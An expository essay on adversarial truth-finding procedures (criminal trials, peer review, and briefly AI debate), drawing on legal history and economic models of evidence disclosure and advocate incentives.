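# Adversarial procedures for finding the truth: when trials, juries, peer review and AI debate work without relying on honest participants

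## What an adversarial procedure asks of the people in it

In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present evidence on a disputed question, and a third party decides it. The best-known example is the criminal trial in England, the United States and other common-law countries. The main alternative is inquisitorial procedure, used for criminal trials in most of continental Europe, in which the official who decides the case or a neutral investigator gathers the evidence. Peer review, in which experts read a paper before a journal accepts it, is more loosely related. Artificial intelligence researchers have adapted the courtroom format into debate, in which two models argue before a judge who is usually less capable than they are.

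The judge is whoever decides the question, whether a professional judge, a jury, an editor or an AI model. A party is a participant who gains or loses by the decision. An advocate is someone rewarded when one side succeeds, whether or not that side is right.

In early 1962 an English jury convicted James Hanratty of murdering Michael Gregsten, and he was hanged. Forty years later the Court of Appeal heard DNA evidence and ruled that it "establishes beyond doubt" that Hanratty was the murderer, as reported in The Herald's *DNA convicts Hanratty beyond doubt*. If the court was right, the lawyers on each side, whose job was to win, served the jury well enough for it to reach the correct answer. Anyone who designs an adversarial procedure or decides whether to trust one needs to know which parts can rely on self-interest and which need somebody to be honest.

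One correct verdict is weak evidence that the procedure that produced it is reliable, since a jury that convicted every defendant would also have convicted Hanratty. A procedure tracks the truth if its verdict would have been different had the facts been different, and no single case can show that.

### Honest statements, complete evidence and correct verdicts

The Hanratty trial also separates three things that people tend to expect together: a correct verdict, honest participants and complete evidence. The court found that the verdict was correct. If so, Hanratty's denial was false, and the jury reached the truth without an honest statement from the person who knew most. Whether the jury had all the evidence is disputed. Hanratty's counsel in 2002, Michael Mansfield, complained of "extensive and inexcusable" non-disclosure. The court held, according to the summary in *Regina v James Hanratty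 (Deceased)* (2002), that the trial was open to criticism by current standards but not fundamentally unfair.

Honesty can also occur without the other two. Suppose a witness sincerely identifies the wrong man, and the receipt that would clear him stays in a drawer because nobody had a reason to look for it. Everyone in court says what they believe, and an innocent man goes to prison. Or suppose a court forces a company to hand over every relevant document, and its managers then lie about what the documents mean. The evidence is complete, but a jury worn out by weeks of accounts may still believe the managers.

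Even an advocate who believes everything he or she says may mislead a judge. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of litigation, argues that playing an adversarial role skews how people interpret the evidence and what they believe about their own case.

Even with complete evidence and honest witnesses, a trial can produce a wrong verdict by design. The standard of proof sets how probable a claim must be before the judge may accept it, and criminal courts set it high to protect the innocent. In *The Search for Truth* (1975), Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, openly accepted that American courts convict some innocent people and acquit far more guilty ones. He was drawing on experience and conversations with other judges, and had no count to offer. Whatever the numbers, a jury that thinks the accused only probably did it must acquit, so it will sometimes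 be wrong about the facts while applying the rule correctly.

### Who does what, and for what reward

In a common-law criminal trial, the police and the prosecutor build the case against the accused, and the defence looks for whatever helps its client. The professional judge rules on points of law and otherwise stays largely passive. *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) describes a decision maker who relies solely on what the litigants put forward. The paper is mainly about civil suits, but the division of labour in criminal trials is much the same. Each side attacks the other's evidence, mainly by cross-examining the other side's witnesses. Critics think cross-examination is as dangerous to honest witnesses as to liars. The lawyers earn fees or salaries and a reputation for winning, and Frankel described the advocate's business as winning "if possible without violating the law".

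A jury usually decides serious contested cases. Jurors are lay people who hear one trial, deliberate in private and return a verdict, generally without giving reasons. They don't profit from either verdict, which removes one reason to decide wrongly but also means they have little to gain from working hard at a tedious case.

In a continental trial, a professional judge runs the inquiry. Police and prosecutors, or in some countries an investigating judge, assemble a file before the hearing. The presiding judge then decides the order of the evidence and often leads the questioning, and the lawyers add their own questions. Parisi notes that the court weighs the evidence by its *intime conviction*, or inner conviction, under few formal rules. These judges are typically career officials whose pay does not depend on who wins.

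The contrast between adversarial and inquisitorial systems is less sharp in practice. Parisi cites comparative work on civil cases which found that continental judges depend heavily on the parties to present the facts, while common-law judges can start their own inquiries but rarely do. Sklansky (2009), in *Anti-Inquisitorialism*, found that American lawyers don't even agree on what makes a procedure inquisitorial, and was not fully convinced that such procedures are worse at uncovering the truth. The labels are most useful for describing who gathers the evidence.

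Peer review has no opposing party. The author gathers the evidence, chooses what to report and hopes for publication, which brings credit and jobs. The editor sends the manuscript to referees, experts in the same field who usually stay anonymous and receive little in return. They look for faults in what the author has chosen to show them. The editor then decides whether to publish, with a journal's reputation to protect and a publication schedule to meet.

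| | Common-law criminal trial | Continental criminal trial | Journal peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers the evidence | Police and prosecution; the defence for its own side | Police, prosecutor or investigating judge; then the trial court | The author |
| Attacks it | The opposing lawyer | The presiding judge, with questions from the lawyers | Referees |
| Decides | A jury, or a professional judge alone | Professional judges, in some courts with lay members | The editor |
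| Main rewards | Lawyers: fees and victories. Jurors: nothing that turns on the verdict | Judges: salary and career. Lawyers: as in common-law trials | Author: credit. Referee: very little. Editor: the journal's standing |

### How lawyers and referees came in

Neither arrangement began as a design for finding truth. For centuries, English courts allowed people accused of felonies (serious crimes) to have a lawyer only to argue points of law. Accuser and accused confronted each other directly, and jurors joined in. *Criminal trial procedure in eighteenth-century England* (Lemmings, 2005) recounts a 1732 London trial in which a burglar testified against his partner in return for immunity. When the burglar described how a woman had disturbed them in the house and how the partner had then gone back for more, a juror asked how he had had the nerve.

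William Hawkins defended the practice in a treatise of 1721. He argued that an honest defence needs no skill, and that the guilty often give themselves away by their speech and bearing when they have to answer for themselves, signs that a hired speaker would hide.

The legal historian John Langbein argues in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century* (1999) that this arrangement broke down because the prosecution became professional first. He points to the solicitors who had begun to investigate cases and prepare witnesses for prosecutors, and to a series of statutes, from 1692 onward, that offered rewards and so made false accusations profitable. As a result, according to Lemmings, thief-takers who lived off those rewards invented evidence and coached witnesses against innocent people. In the 1730s the judges began to let defence lawyers examine and cross-examine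 witnesses, which added a second partisan to offset the first but made nobody more honest.

Lemmings notes that Langbein conjectures the judges' reasons, so this account of them is partly guesswork. The English scandals were also not the only reason courts came to admit defence counsel. Larson (2023) argues in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America* that American jurisdictions admitted defence lawyers in felony cases before England did.

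In 1800 two-thirds of the trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, still had no lawyers, and defence counsel could not address the jury directly until an Act of 1836. But where lawyers appeared, they shifted the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. In 1790 William Garrow defended a coachman accused of stealing a harness. He questioned the prosecution's witnesses, announced that he would call none of his own and advised his client to say nothing. The judge directed an acquittal. The new kind of trial tested the accusation much harder than the old one had, but the court lost the testimony of the accused.

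Peer review began later than 1665, the date given in a popular story that credits the first editor of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces that story to a 1971 sociology paper whose authors had misread or misdated some of the editor's letters. Refereeing in something like the modern sense grew out of an 1831 proposal by William Whewell, who wanted two Fellows of the Society to write a joint, signed and published report on each paper. Whewell and his fellow referee disagreed about the first paper and struggled to draft a report that both would sign. The reports survived as confidential advice. In the 1840s and 1850s their purpose was to save the Society from embarrassment, and referees did not necessarily have to judge whether the findings were true.

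Even a century later, refereeing was optional. When the American journal *Physical Review* sent Albert Einstein a referee's comments in 1936, he replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the manuscript to specialists, and took it elsewhere. *Nature* did not require external review until 1973, and Baldwin said in an interview for The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018) that many commercial journals did not referee every paper until well into the 1970s or even the 1980s. Baldwin attributes the spread of refereeing to overworked editors and politics. As US government funding grew, members of Congress demanded more control over research grants, and at hearings in 1975 scientists answered that review by colleagues was indispensable to science. Researchers did not study in earnest how well refereeing catches errors until later.

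### Can good structure replace good character?

Immanuel Kant famously expressed the hope that institutions can work without relying on good people in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he argued that the problem of organising a state "can be solved even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". He was replying to the objection that a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil wants laws to protect him but is secretly inclined to exempt himself from them. A good constitution sets these inclinations against one another, so that the devils behave in public as if they did not have them.

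Kant was writing about lawful conduct. His devils restrain each other because they can see an offence and enforce coercive laws against it. But a lie told by the only witness, or a document that goes missing, may never be noticed. His argument applies to finding the truth only to the extent that somebody has both the motive and the means to detect deception.

Karl Popper made a similar claim about science in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, in a passage quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). He held that objectivity comes from scientists' "friendly-hostile co-operation", not from individual scientists trying to be objective. A scientist may be completely convinced of a theory, but rivals will take that as a challenge. They settle the dispute by observations that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat.

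Repeating an experiment gives science a check on false reports that a criminal court lacks, because a court cannot rerun the crime. But this check works only if somebody spends the time and money to repeat the experiment and then reports the result truthfully.

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) formalized part of this tradition mathematically. They argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses which of several theories to work on. Each choice yields a result whose value depends partly on chance, and scientists see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A method for choosing succeeds if the probability of choosing a best option approaches one as inquiry continues.

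Scientists who would each find the best theory alone can fail to find it as a group. Suppose that at round *n* a scientist tries a theory at random with probability 1/*n*^(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the number of experiments she has observed and *y* the number she has performed, and otherwise works on whichever theory has done best so far. The rule looks sensible because someone with more evidence has less need to explore. If she works alone, *x* = *y* and she explores at the rate 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which means that she never stops giving each theory another chance, and in the long run she finds the best one. If she has two equally busy colleagues and observes their experiments too, *x*/*y* becomes 3 and the rate becomes 1/*n*³, whose sum is finite, at about 1.2. All three scientists will then almost surely stop exploring at some point, and a few unlucky early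 results can leave them stuck on an inferior theory.

In the reverse case, the scientists are stubborn. Each has a pet theory, returns to it with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise follows whatever has worked best. A scientist working alone may settle on the wrong theory, because he never tries the alternatives. But if the scientists form a connected network and every theory is someone's pet theory, someone keeps testing the best one, its results spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the whole community settles on a best option.

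This result about bias is narrower than it may seem. It supports tolerating partisans but does not cover forgers, because the stubborn scientists all show their neighbours their true results and all eventually give way to evidence. Success is also guaranteed only in the limit of endless inquiry, which does not help a court with a deadline. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that under a stricter standard, which requires a method to succeed in whatever group it is used, a group made up entirely of good individuals does succeed. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism when anyone explains a real group's success by the irrationality of its members.

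Frankel's lecture gives reasons to think that an adversarial procedure, however well designed, still needs some integrity from the people in it. He thought advocates serve the truth only when it suits the client, so the judge, whose assigned task is to be nonpartisan, has to be different. Even Monroe Freedman, a law dean whom Frankel quotes as a defender of single-minded advocacy, assumed "an impartial judge over both" sides.

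Institutions may also produce impartial judges, and English history gives this idea some support. Langbein notes that judges openly favoured the Crown in treason trials under the later Stuart kings, and that distrust of them helped persuade Parliament to allow defence counsel in treason cases in 1696. An Act of 1701 then secured the judges' independence, which took away much of their reason to please the king.

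I find no way, however, to carry that answer all the way down.

Secure tenure removes a judge's motive to favour one side, but it doesn't give the judge a reason to follow a dull and difficult argument to its end. Paying judges for correct verdicts would, but whoever paid them would already need to know the correct verdict, which would make the trial unnecessary. Appeals and published reasons help, but the people who review the case also need a reason to follow the argument.

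Frankel observed that courts wait for the parties to bring evidence and almost never know what the parties have chosen to leave out. Even an impartial, hard-working judge cannot weigh a document that nobody produces. Either the person who holds it must be willing to hand it over, or an opponent must have enough to gain from finding it.

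## Will opposed interests bring the evidence out?

Even a dishonest party may hand over damaging evidence if withholding it would hurt them more. Economists study when this happens in the theory of disclosure, which mostly concerns hard evidence, the kind a party can withhold but cannot forge. Someone designing a procedure can use this theory to work out how much a suspicious judge can learn from one party alone, and when the judge also needs that party's opponent.

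### One party and a suspicious judge

Suppose the owner of a warehouse sues an electrician over a fire. The warehouse held 100 crates, each worth 1, and the owner has an inventory showing how many burned. The judge knows that she has it and that she could not have forged it. He considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely and will award his best estimate of the loss. The owner wants as much as she can get, and she is allowed to withhold the inventory.

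If the judge read nothing into her silence, he would award 50, the average. But then any owner who had lost more than 50 crates would show the inventory. Only owners with smaller losses would stay silent, so a judge who realized this would lower the award for silence to 25. Owners who had lost more than 25 crates would then show the inventory too. Silence would now suggest a loss of 25 or less, about 12 on average, and the same reasoning would repeat until the award for silence reached zero. Every owner with a loss would therefore prove it, and the judge would learn the exact number even though no owner cares about informing him.

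Sanford Grossman made this argument in a 1981 paper on warranties. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman who may report or conceal data about a product but may not misreport them. The salesman can also be vague, for example by saying truthfully that the quality is at least 40. The buyer then assumes the worst the statement allows, a quality of exactly 40, so the salesman gains nothing by being vague.

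In Milgrom's proof, the salesman could always reveal everything, so he will only make a report that leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the truth. The buyer understands this, so the buyer's estimates cannot be too high on average. Since they are also never too low, they must be exactly right every time.

The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom admits that this assumption is extreme, since it amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data, such as three of ten test results. The salesman then reports the best three. The buyer concludes that the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but cannot tell whether they are slightly worse or disastrous.

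### An opponent in place of suspicion

Many judges know too little to recognize what they should be suspicious of. A juror may take an inventory at face value, or not know what records a warehouse keeps. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between the parties can make up for this. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition. For a naive or poorly informed judge, competition is not enough in general, but it can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

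Suppose that 70 of the 100 crates burned, and that the owner can now prove the fate of each crate separately. A naive judge accepts whatever the parties prove and assumes that half of any unmentioned crates burned. If only the owner speaks, she proves that the 70 crates burned and says nothing about the other 30. The judge adds half of those and awards 85.

Now suppose the electrician has a copy of the inventory. He proves that 30 crates survived, and the award falls to 70. No other figure can last. If the estimate is below 70, the owner has not yet proved the loss of at least one burned crate, and she gains by proving it. If the estimate is above 70, the electrician has not yet mentioned at least one surviving crate, and he gains by mentioning it.

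The judge's starting assumption does not change the result. If he presumes that every unmentioned crate burned, he starts at 100 and the electrician brings him down to 70. If he presumes that they all survived, he starts at 0 and the owner brings him up to 70. He also does not have to guess anyone's motives.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarize Milgrom and Roberts's condition as a requirement that some party wants the facts known, whatever they are. A dispute over an amount of money easily meets this condition, because any mistake in the award costs one side exactly what it gives the other.

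Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, reach a similar conclusion about parties who choose which experiments to run and whose gains and losses cancel out. In their model, most such preferences lead the parties to reveal everything. The exceptions arise when a party's payoff rises in a straight line with the judge's belief. An experiment may then help or hurt that party, but its average payoff stays the same, so it has no reason to run one.

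### When the judge does not know who has the evidence

The inventory may have burned along with the crates. If the judge cannot rule this out, an owner with a small loss can hide her inventory and pass for an owner who never had one.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, analyse this situation. A party shows any evidence above some threshold and hides the rest. If showing and hiding are both free, the threshold is equal to the judge's estimate after silence, because a party at that point gains nothing either way. For the warehouse, let *p* be the probability that the owner has an inventory and *t* the threshold as a fraction of 100. An owner without an inventory has lost half the crates on average, and an owner who is hiding one has lost *t*/2. The threshold therefore satisfies

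*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p* × *t* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *t*].

If the owner is as likely as not to have an inventory, *t* is about 0.41. An owner who has one shows it if she lost more than 41 crates, and the judge awards 41 to anyone who shows nothing. An owner who lost 10 crates and hides her inventory therefore receives 31 more than she lost. An owner whose inventory burned has lost 50 crates on average and also receives 41, so the judge's suspicion of the others leaves her 9 short on average. Even if the probability of having an inventory rises to 90 per cent, owners who have one hide losses below about 24 crates.

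*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that uncertainty about whether a party is informed rules out complete truth-telling. It also gives conditions under which a decision maker should consult the more expert of two parties, no matter how much that party's interests differ from the decision maker's.

An opponent with a copy of the inventory would reveal what the owner hides. But the opponent may have only his own, separate evidence. Kartik and colleagues show that each party then hides exactly as much as it would have hidden alone, if messages cost nothing. The judge still learns more, because there are now two sources.

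Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, nevertheless finds the adversarial procedure strictly better than an arbitrator's own investigation, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. He attributes this to the burden of proof, which lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive. An investigator's failure to find evidence may not favor either side, but an arbitrator can learn from a party's silence by considering how likely that party was to have had favorable evidence.

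Suppose the only question is whether the electrician's wiring was faulty, and the chances are even. If it was faulty, the owner has a 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it. If it was sound, the electrician has only a 30 per cent chance of being able to prove that. Each side shows proof only when it helps their case. Both will be silent in 10 per cent of cases if the wiring was faulty and 70 per cent if it was sound, so their silence is seven times as likely if the wiring was sound.

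The judge should therefore place the burden on the owner, who would probably have proof if any existed. He will then be wrong in 5 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent if he places it on the electrician. An investigator who can discover the truth in 60 per cent of cases, the average for the two parties, must guess in the rest and will be wrong in 20 per cent of cases overall.

The advantage in this example comes entirely from the difference between the parties. If each had a 60 per cent chance of holding proof, silence from both would favour neither, and the judge would do no better than the investigator. The judge also has to know which party is better informed. Gentzkow and Kamenica also point out that in Shin's comparison the two advocates receive two independent draws of information, while the investigator receives one.

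In practice, international tribunals may draw an adverse inference from a party's silence when it is inconsistent with that party's position in the case, according to *Shifting the Burden of Proof in the Practice of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal*.

### The price of showing and the price of hiding

Kartik and colleagues qualify arguments like Shin's by including the costs of showing and hiding evidence. Showing it can be expensive because lawyers have to sort and redact documents, and a document may give away a trade secret. Hiding it can be expensive too. In January 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

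Whether an opponent encourages disclosure depends on which of these costs is larger. When showing evidence costs more than withholding it, a party undecided between the two has a slightly better case than the judge would infer from silence. It expects the opponent's evidence to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so it saves the expense and says nothing. Adding a second party can therefore leave the judge worse informed, even if the two have opposed interests.

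When hiding evidence carries a penalty and disclosing it does not, a party undecided between the two has a slightly worse case than the judge would infer from silence. It expects the opponent's evidence to reveal some of that weakness, which makes hiding less worthwhile. Each party's disclosure therefore encourages the other's, and the judge always benefits from an additional party.

A designer who brings in an opponent should therefore also make concealing evidence worse for a party than disclosing it. A penalty can do this only if the party thinks someone may find out. Kartik and colleagues give the example of American prosecutors, for whom concealment may be worse than disclosure because they have a duty, called the Brady obligation, to hand over evidence that favours the accused.

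### When both sides prefer silence

Parties with opposed interests in a case may still both want to keep some evidence from the judge. Suppose a divorcing couple disputes maintenance, and each has been hiding cash income from the tax authority. The husband could prove that his wife earns more than she admits, but she would then prove the same about him. Both keep quiet, and the court calculates the payment from two false figures.

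Gentzkow and Kamenica note that this can happen whenever parties speak in turn. Each may hold back a fact it wants the judge to know, because mentioning it would provoke further revelations it would like much less. If the couple cared only about dividing the money, at least one of them would gain from correcting the figures. They share an interest in silence because of the tax authority, which is not a party to the case, so a designer who looks only at the dispute would miss that shared interest.

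### When each side controls its own evidence

Competition can even reduce disclosure. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given consumer. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either publish information that tells consumers whether its drug will work for them or publish nothing.

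| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% of consumers buy its drug | 40% |
| Company publishes | 20% | 34% |

If both companies published, each would sell to 34 per cent of consumers, compared with 25 per cent if neither did. But a company that publishes loses the consumers who learn that its drug will not work for them, and many of them switch to the rival's untested drug. Each company therefore does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does. The companies would have informed the public if they had acted as a cartel instead of competing.

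The outcome can change if each company can publish information about the other's drug. Each would then reveal where its rival's product fails, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is certain not to reveal less than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if any one party could produce as much information alone as all of them could together. Their proof assumes that all parties act at once and that producing evidence is free, which it rarely is.

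For a court, the equivalent is a right to inspect and test what the other side holds. A defence laboratory that can retest the prosecution's blood sample need not rely on the prosecution to report a doubtful result. If Hanratty's counsel was right about the non-disclosure, the defence could not get the missing material, even though it had a strong motive to use it.

### When parties can stretch the evidence

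Most evidence is easier to distort than an inventory that nobody can forge. An expert can favour the client who pays, and a witness can report more than he saw. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models a dispute over damages in which both parties know the true figure and either can misstate it. A party that testifies pays a fixed cost plus half the square of the distance between its claim and the true figure.

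Suppose the judge expects damages of 50, the truth is 70 and the fixed cost is 10. The plaintiff testifies that the damages are about 71. She stops there because exaggerating further would cost her more than it added to the award. The judge knows these costs, works out how much a plaintiff in her position would exaggerate, and awards exactly 70. The defendant doesn't testify. In this model the parties never both testify, because at least one of them could always do better by not appearing.

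Now suppose the true figure is 55. Proving it would gain the plaintiff 5 but cost her 10, so she says nothing and the judge awards 50. For the same reason, no one reports a true figure within 10 of the judge's expectation. The judge's awards are therefore slightly off in ordinary cases and accurate in unusual ones, though the unusual cases involve some exaggeration.

Emons and Fluet compare this with an inquisitorial procedure in which the judge decides whom to hear and the parties must testify when called. The inquisitorial procedure does better if the judge cares very little about errors, since he can hear nobody and save the expense, or if he cares a great deal, since he can always require testimony. The adversarial procedure can do better when errors matter moderately and testimony is expensive. The parties then come forward only when the expected award would be far from the truth.

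The judge's correction works only because he knows how much it costs a party to lie. If he does not know what a party must pay for a pliable expert, he cannot tell how much to subtract.

Sanesi and Vaccari's *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) studies a judge who must choose between two actions after hearing from one or two biased sources. The first action is right if a true value is positive, and the second is right if it is negative. In one numerical example, a source that favours the first action reports 0.1 whenever the true value lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The judge cannot tell from this report whether the value is positive or negative, and wrongly takes the first action when it is negative.

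Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the judge if that source loses enough by lying. As that loss grows, the mistakes the second source causes disappear, while its presence still restrains the first. A second source that loses little by lying may introduce distortions. A sufficiently sceptical judge can sometimes do better with one source than with two, so the case for competition depends partly on which equilibrium the participants settle into. Sanesi and Vaccari propose a rule for selecting an equilibrium but claim it only for models of this kind.

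### When the judge cannot recognise what he sees

It mattered that the naive judge in the warehouse case counted a crate as surviving once the electrician proved that it had. An opponent can correct what a judge assumes before the hearing, but perhaps not how the judge weighs the evidence.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes two models that differ on this point. In 1996 Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi modelled a jury that starts out biased and treats the parties' selected evidence as a random sample. In their numerical examples the jury still reached the right answer. In 2000 Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino made the bias multiply the jury's estimate instead of adding to it, and made the jury's perception of an argument depend on its scale. Competition between the parties then failed to remove the bias and could make it worse.

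The warehouse case shows a similar difference. Suppose the judge distrusts electricians and counts only half of what the electrician proves. The owner proves that 70 crates burned, and the electrician proves that 30 survived, but the judge counts only 15 of those. He treats the other 15 as unmentioned, assumes half of them burned, and awards 77.5. The electrician has no more evidence with which to correct the error.

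A judge may also miss decisive evidence among everything else. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another with useless messages, but courts and journals cannot safely assume this. Arguments too long for the judge to check are a particular problem when the contestants are machines.

### A checklist

A designer should check the four conditions below before relying on opposed parties to produce the evidence. The first is the hardest to monitor, because two parties who argue fiercely about everything else can easily hide that they are both keeping quiet about the same thing. It is harder for them to keep quiet if the judge can ask his own questions or if a third party with different interests takes part.

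| Condition | What it requires | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests, whatever the truth is | For every possible answer, some party gains if the judge learns it | Both sides avoid the same question, or both object when the judge asks it |
| Access to the evidence | The party that would gain from a piece of evidence can obtain it or test it | One side can only criticise what the other has chosen to produce, and its requests to inspect the rest go unanswered |
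| Costly forgery | A false document or statement costs a party more than it is likely to gain | The two sides produce records that cannot both be genuine, and nobody pays a penalty when one turns out to be false |
| A judge who recognises decisive evidence | The judge changes his mind once a party shows him the evidence that settles the question | In test cases, judges reach the same verdict with the decisive document as without it |

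## Who should gather the evidence, and how should they be paid?

The owner in the warehouse case already had her inventory, and the judge only had to get her to show it. In most disputes, someone must first find the evidence. Tracing witnesses, testing wiring and reading old invoices take time, and whoever does the work will want to be paid. The designer of the procedure can hire one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides, or have two advocates each look for evidence on one side.

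Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two advocates can produce the same evidence for less money than one investigator, although one investigator sounds both fairer and cheaper. Their argument depends on how people who look for evidence are usually paid.

### The price of a second search

Nobody can describe a good piece of evidence before it is found, so a contract can rarely reward evidence itself, but it can easily reward a result. For example, a claimant's lawyer may earn more if the claimant wins, regardless of how good the argument was. Tirole's lecture *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), which draws on his work with Dewatripont, uses a simple model to show how such rewards affect a neutral investigator.

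Suppose a city council will split a grant equally between a hospital and a school unless it learns of a good reason to favour one of them. Looking for a reason to favour the hospital takes time and effort worth *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The same is true of looking for a reason to favour the school. If the council hears a reason for one side only, that side gets the whole grant. If it hears reasons for both, they cancel out and it splits the grant, as it would if it had heard nothing.

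The council cannot see how hard an investigator has worked. If she investigates both sides and finds a reason to support each, the council splits the grant equally, just as it would if she had not investigated at all. Paying her for an equal split would let her earn money without doing any work, so the council pays her only when one side gets the whole grant.

Suppose *K* is 1, *x* is 0.3, and the investigator already plans to search the hospital's side. If she also searches the school's side, she gains the payment when only the second search succeeds (a 21 per cent chance) and loses it when both succeed (a 9 per cent chance). The second search therefore raises her chance of being paid by only 12 percentage points, so the council must offer her 1/0.12, or about 8.33, to make that search worth its cost of 1.

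In general she needs *K*/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)) for each decision that departs from the equal split. When *x* reaches one half, the second search is as likely to lose her the payment as to earn it, and no amount will persuade her to do both searches. An investigator who is good at finding evidence can therefore be harder to hire for both sides than a mediocre one. Paying more for one side than for the other doesn't help, because the two payments must still average at least 8.33.

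An advocate for the hospital does not have this problem, because nothing she finds can hurt her. She wins if she finds a reason and the school's advocate does not, which happens 21 per cent of the time if both search. She therefore needs to be paid only *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)), or about 4.76, when she wins.

| | One investigator | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| Payment when one side gets the whole grant | 8.33 | 4.76, to the winner |
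| Chance of such a decision | 42% | 42% |
| Average total pay | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| Cost of the two searches | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Payment needed if *x* is 0.5 | No payment is enough | 4.00 |

The council gets the same evidence either way, but the investigator costs it 1.50 more on average. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) builds on the 1999 model and arrives at the same payment for an advocate who has one chance to search. In this version, *x* is the probability that a reason exists multiplied by the probability that a search will then find it.

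The advocates' advantage disappears if the council can pay for evidence directly. A reward of *K*/*x*, or 3.33, for each reason found would get one investigator to search both sides, at an average cost of 2. Tirole admits that he overstates the case for rewards based only on decisions, since people close to an official will remember how well he argued as well as whether he won. But *Partisan Advocates* finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents even when contracts can depend on the information the agents provide.

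### Evidence that the searcher can hide

The calculation for the investigator assumes that she reports everything she finds. But she earns nothing if she reports both reasons, so when she finds both, she does better to withhold one. If she can do this, a second search can no longer lose her the payment, and she will make both searches for 4.76. However, in the 9 per cent of cases in which she finds both reasons, one side gets a whole grant that the council should have split.

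Advocates hide evidence too. The hospital's advocate may find a reason to favour the school while looking for reasons to favour the hospital. She will keep quiet about it, and if the school's advocate has missed it, the council will split a grant that the school should have received in full. Tirole expects advocates to produce too many compromises for this reason, and a single investigator to produce too many one-sided decisions.

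Paying advocates is also harder when they search in more than one round. Beniers and colleagues give each advocate two rounds to search. If the hospital's advocate finds a reason in the first round, the school's advocate can no longer win the whole grant, and she will stop looking unless she also earns something for an equal split. But paying for equal splits rewards advocates who do nothing, so the council must pay even more for a win.

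Suppose a reason exists half the time and one round of searching finds an existing reason 60 per cent of the time, so *x* is still 0.3 in the first round. By their formulas, each advocate must receive 5.83 for an equal split and 11.67 for a win, and earns an average of 4.13 after the cost of searching.

They suggest letting one side search first and setting the other side's reward once the result is known. If the hospital's advocate has found a reason, the school's advocate earns 3.33 for securing an equal split. If not, she earns 3.33 for winning the whole grant. With one round each, neither advocate makes a profit. The council either gets less searching or waits longer for its decision.

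Sometimes nobody pays the experts who gather evidence, because they already care about the outcome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, find that when the experts' preferences are fairly simple, each searches less when the other searches more. A judge may therefore learn more from one biased expert than from two with opposite biases.

The effect of competitive pay may also depend on what the people gathering evidence know about each other. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024), competitive pay could be associated with more evidence gathering when participants knew nothing about their peers, but was associated with less when they could see both what their peers did and how well it worked. The participants were gathering information to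 reduce the risk in their own work and did not argue opposite sides of a question, so the result is only suggestive for courts.

### Law students who bought facts

Defenders of adversarial procedure often claim that partisan lawyers find more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this on 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in an invented criminal case. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, had been gambling heavily together when, in a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something in his direction. Adams stabbed him in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed.

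The students had five chances to buy facts about the case from the experimenter. They paid in points, which they believed would affect their earnings, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students were advocates, whose earnings depended partly on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their earnings. The researchers told each student whether the opposing lawyer was an advocate or neutral. They also controlled the evidence so that 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student found favoured that student's own side.

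The advocates searched harder than neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25 per cent of the facts were in their favour, advocates bought about 26 facts on average, while neutral students in the same position bought about 20. When 50 or 75 per cent were in their favour, advocates bought slightly fewer facts than neutral students, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

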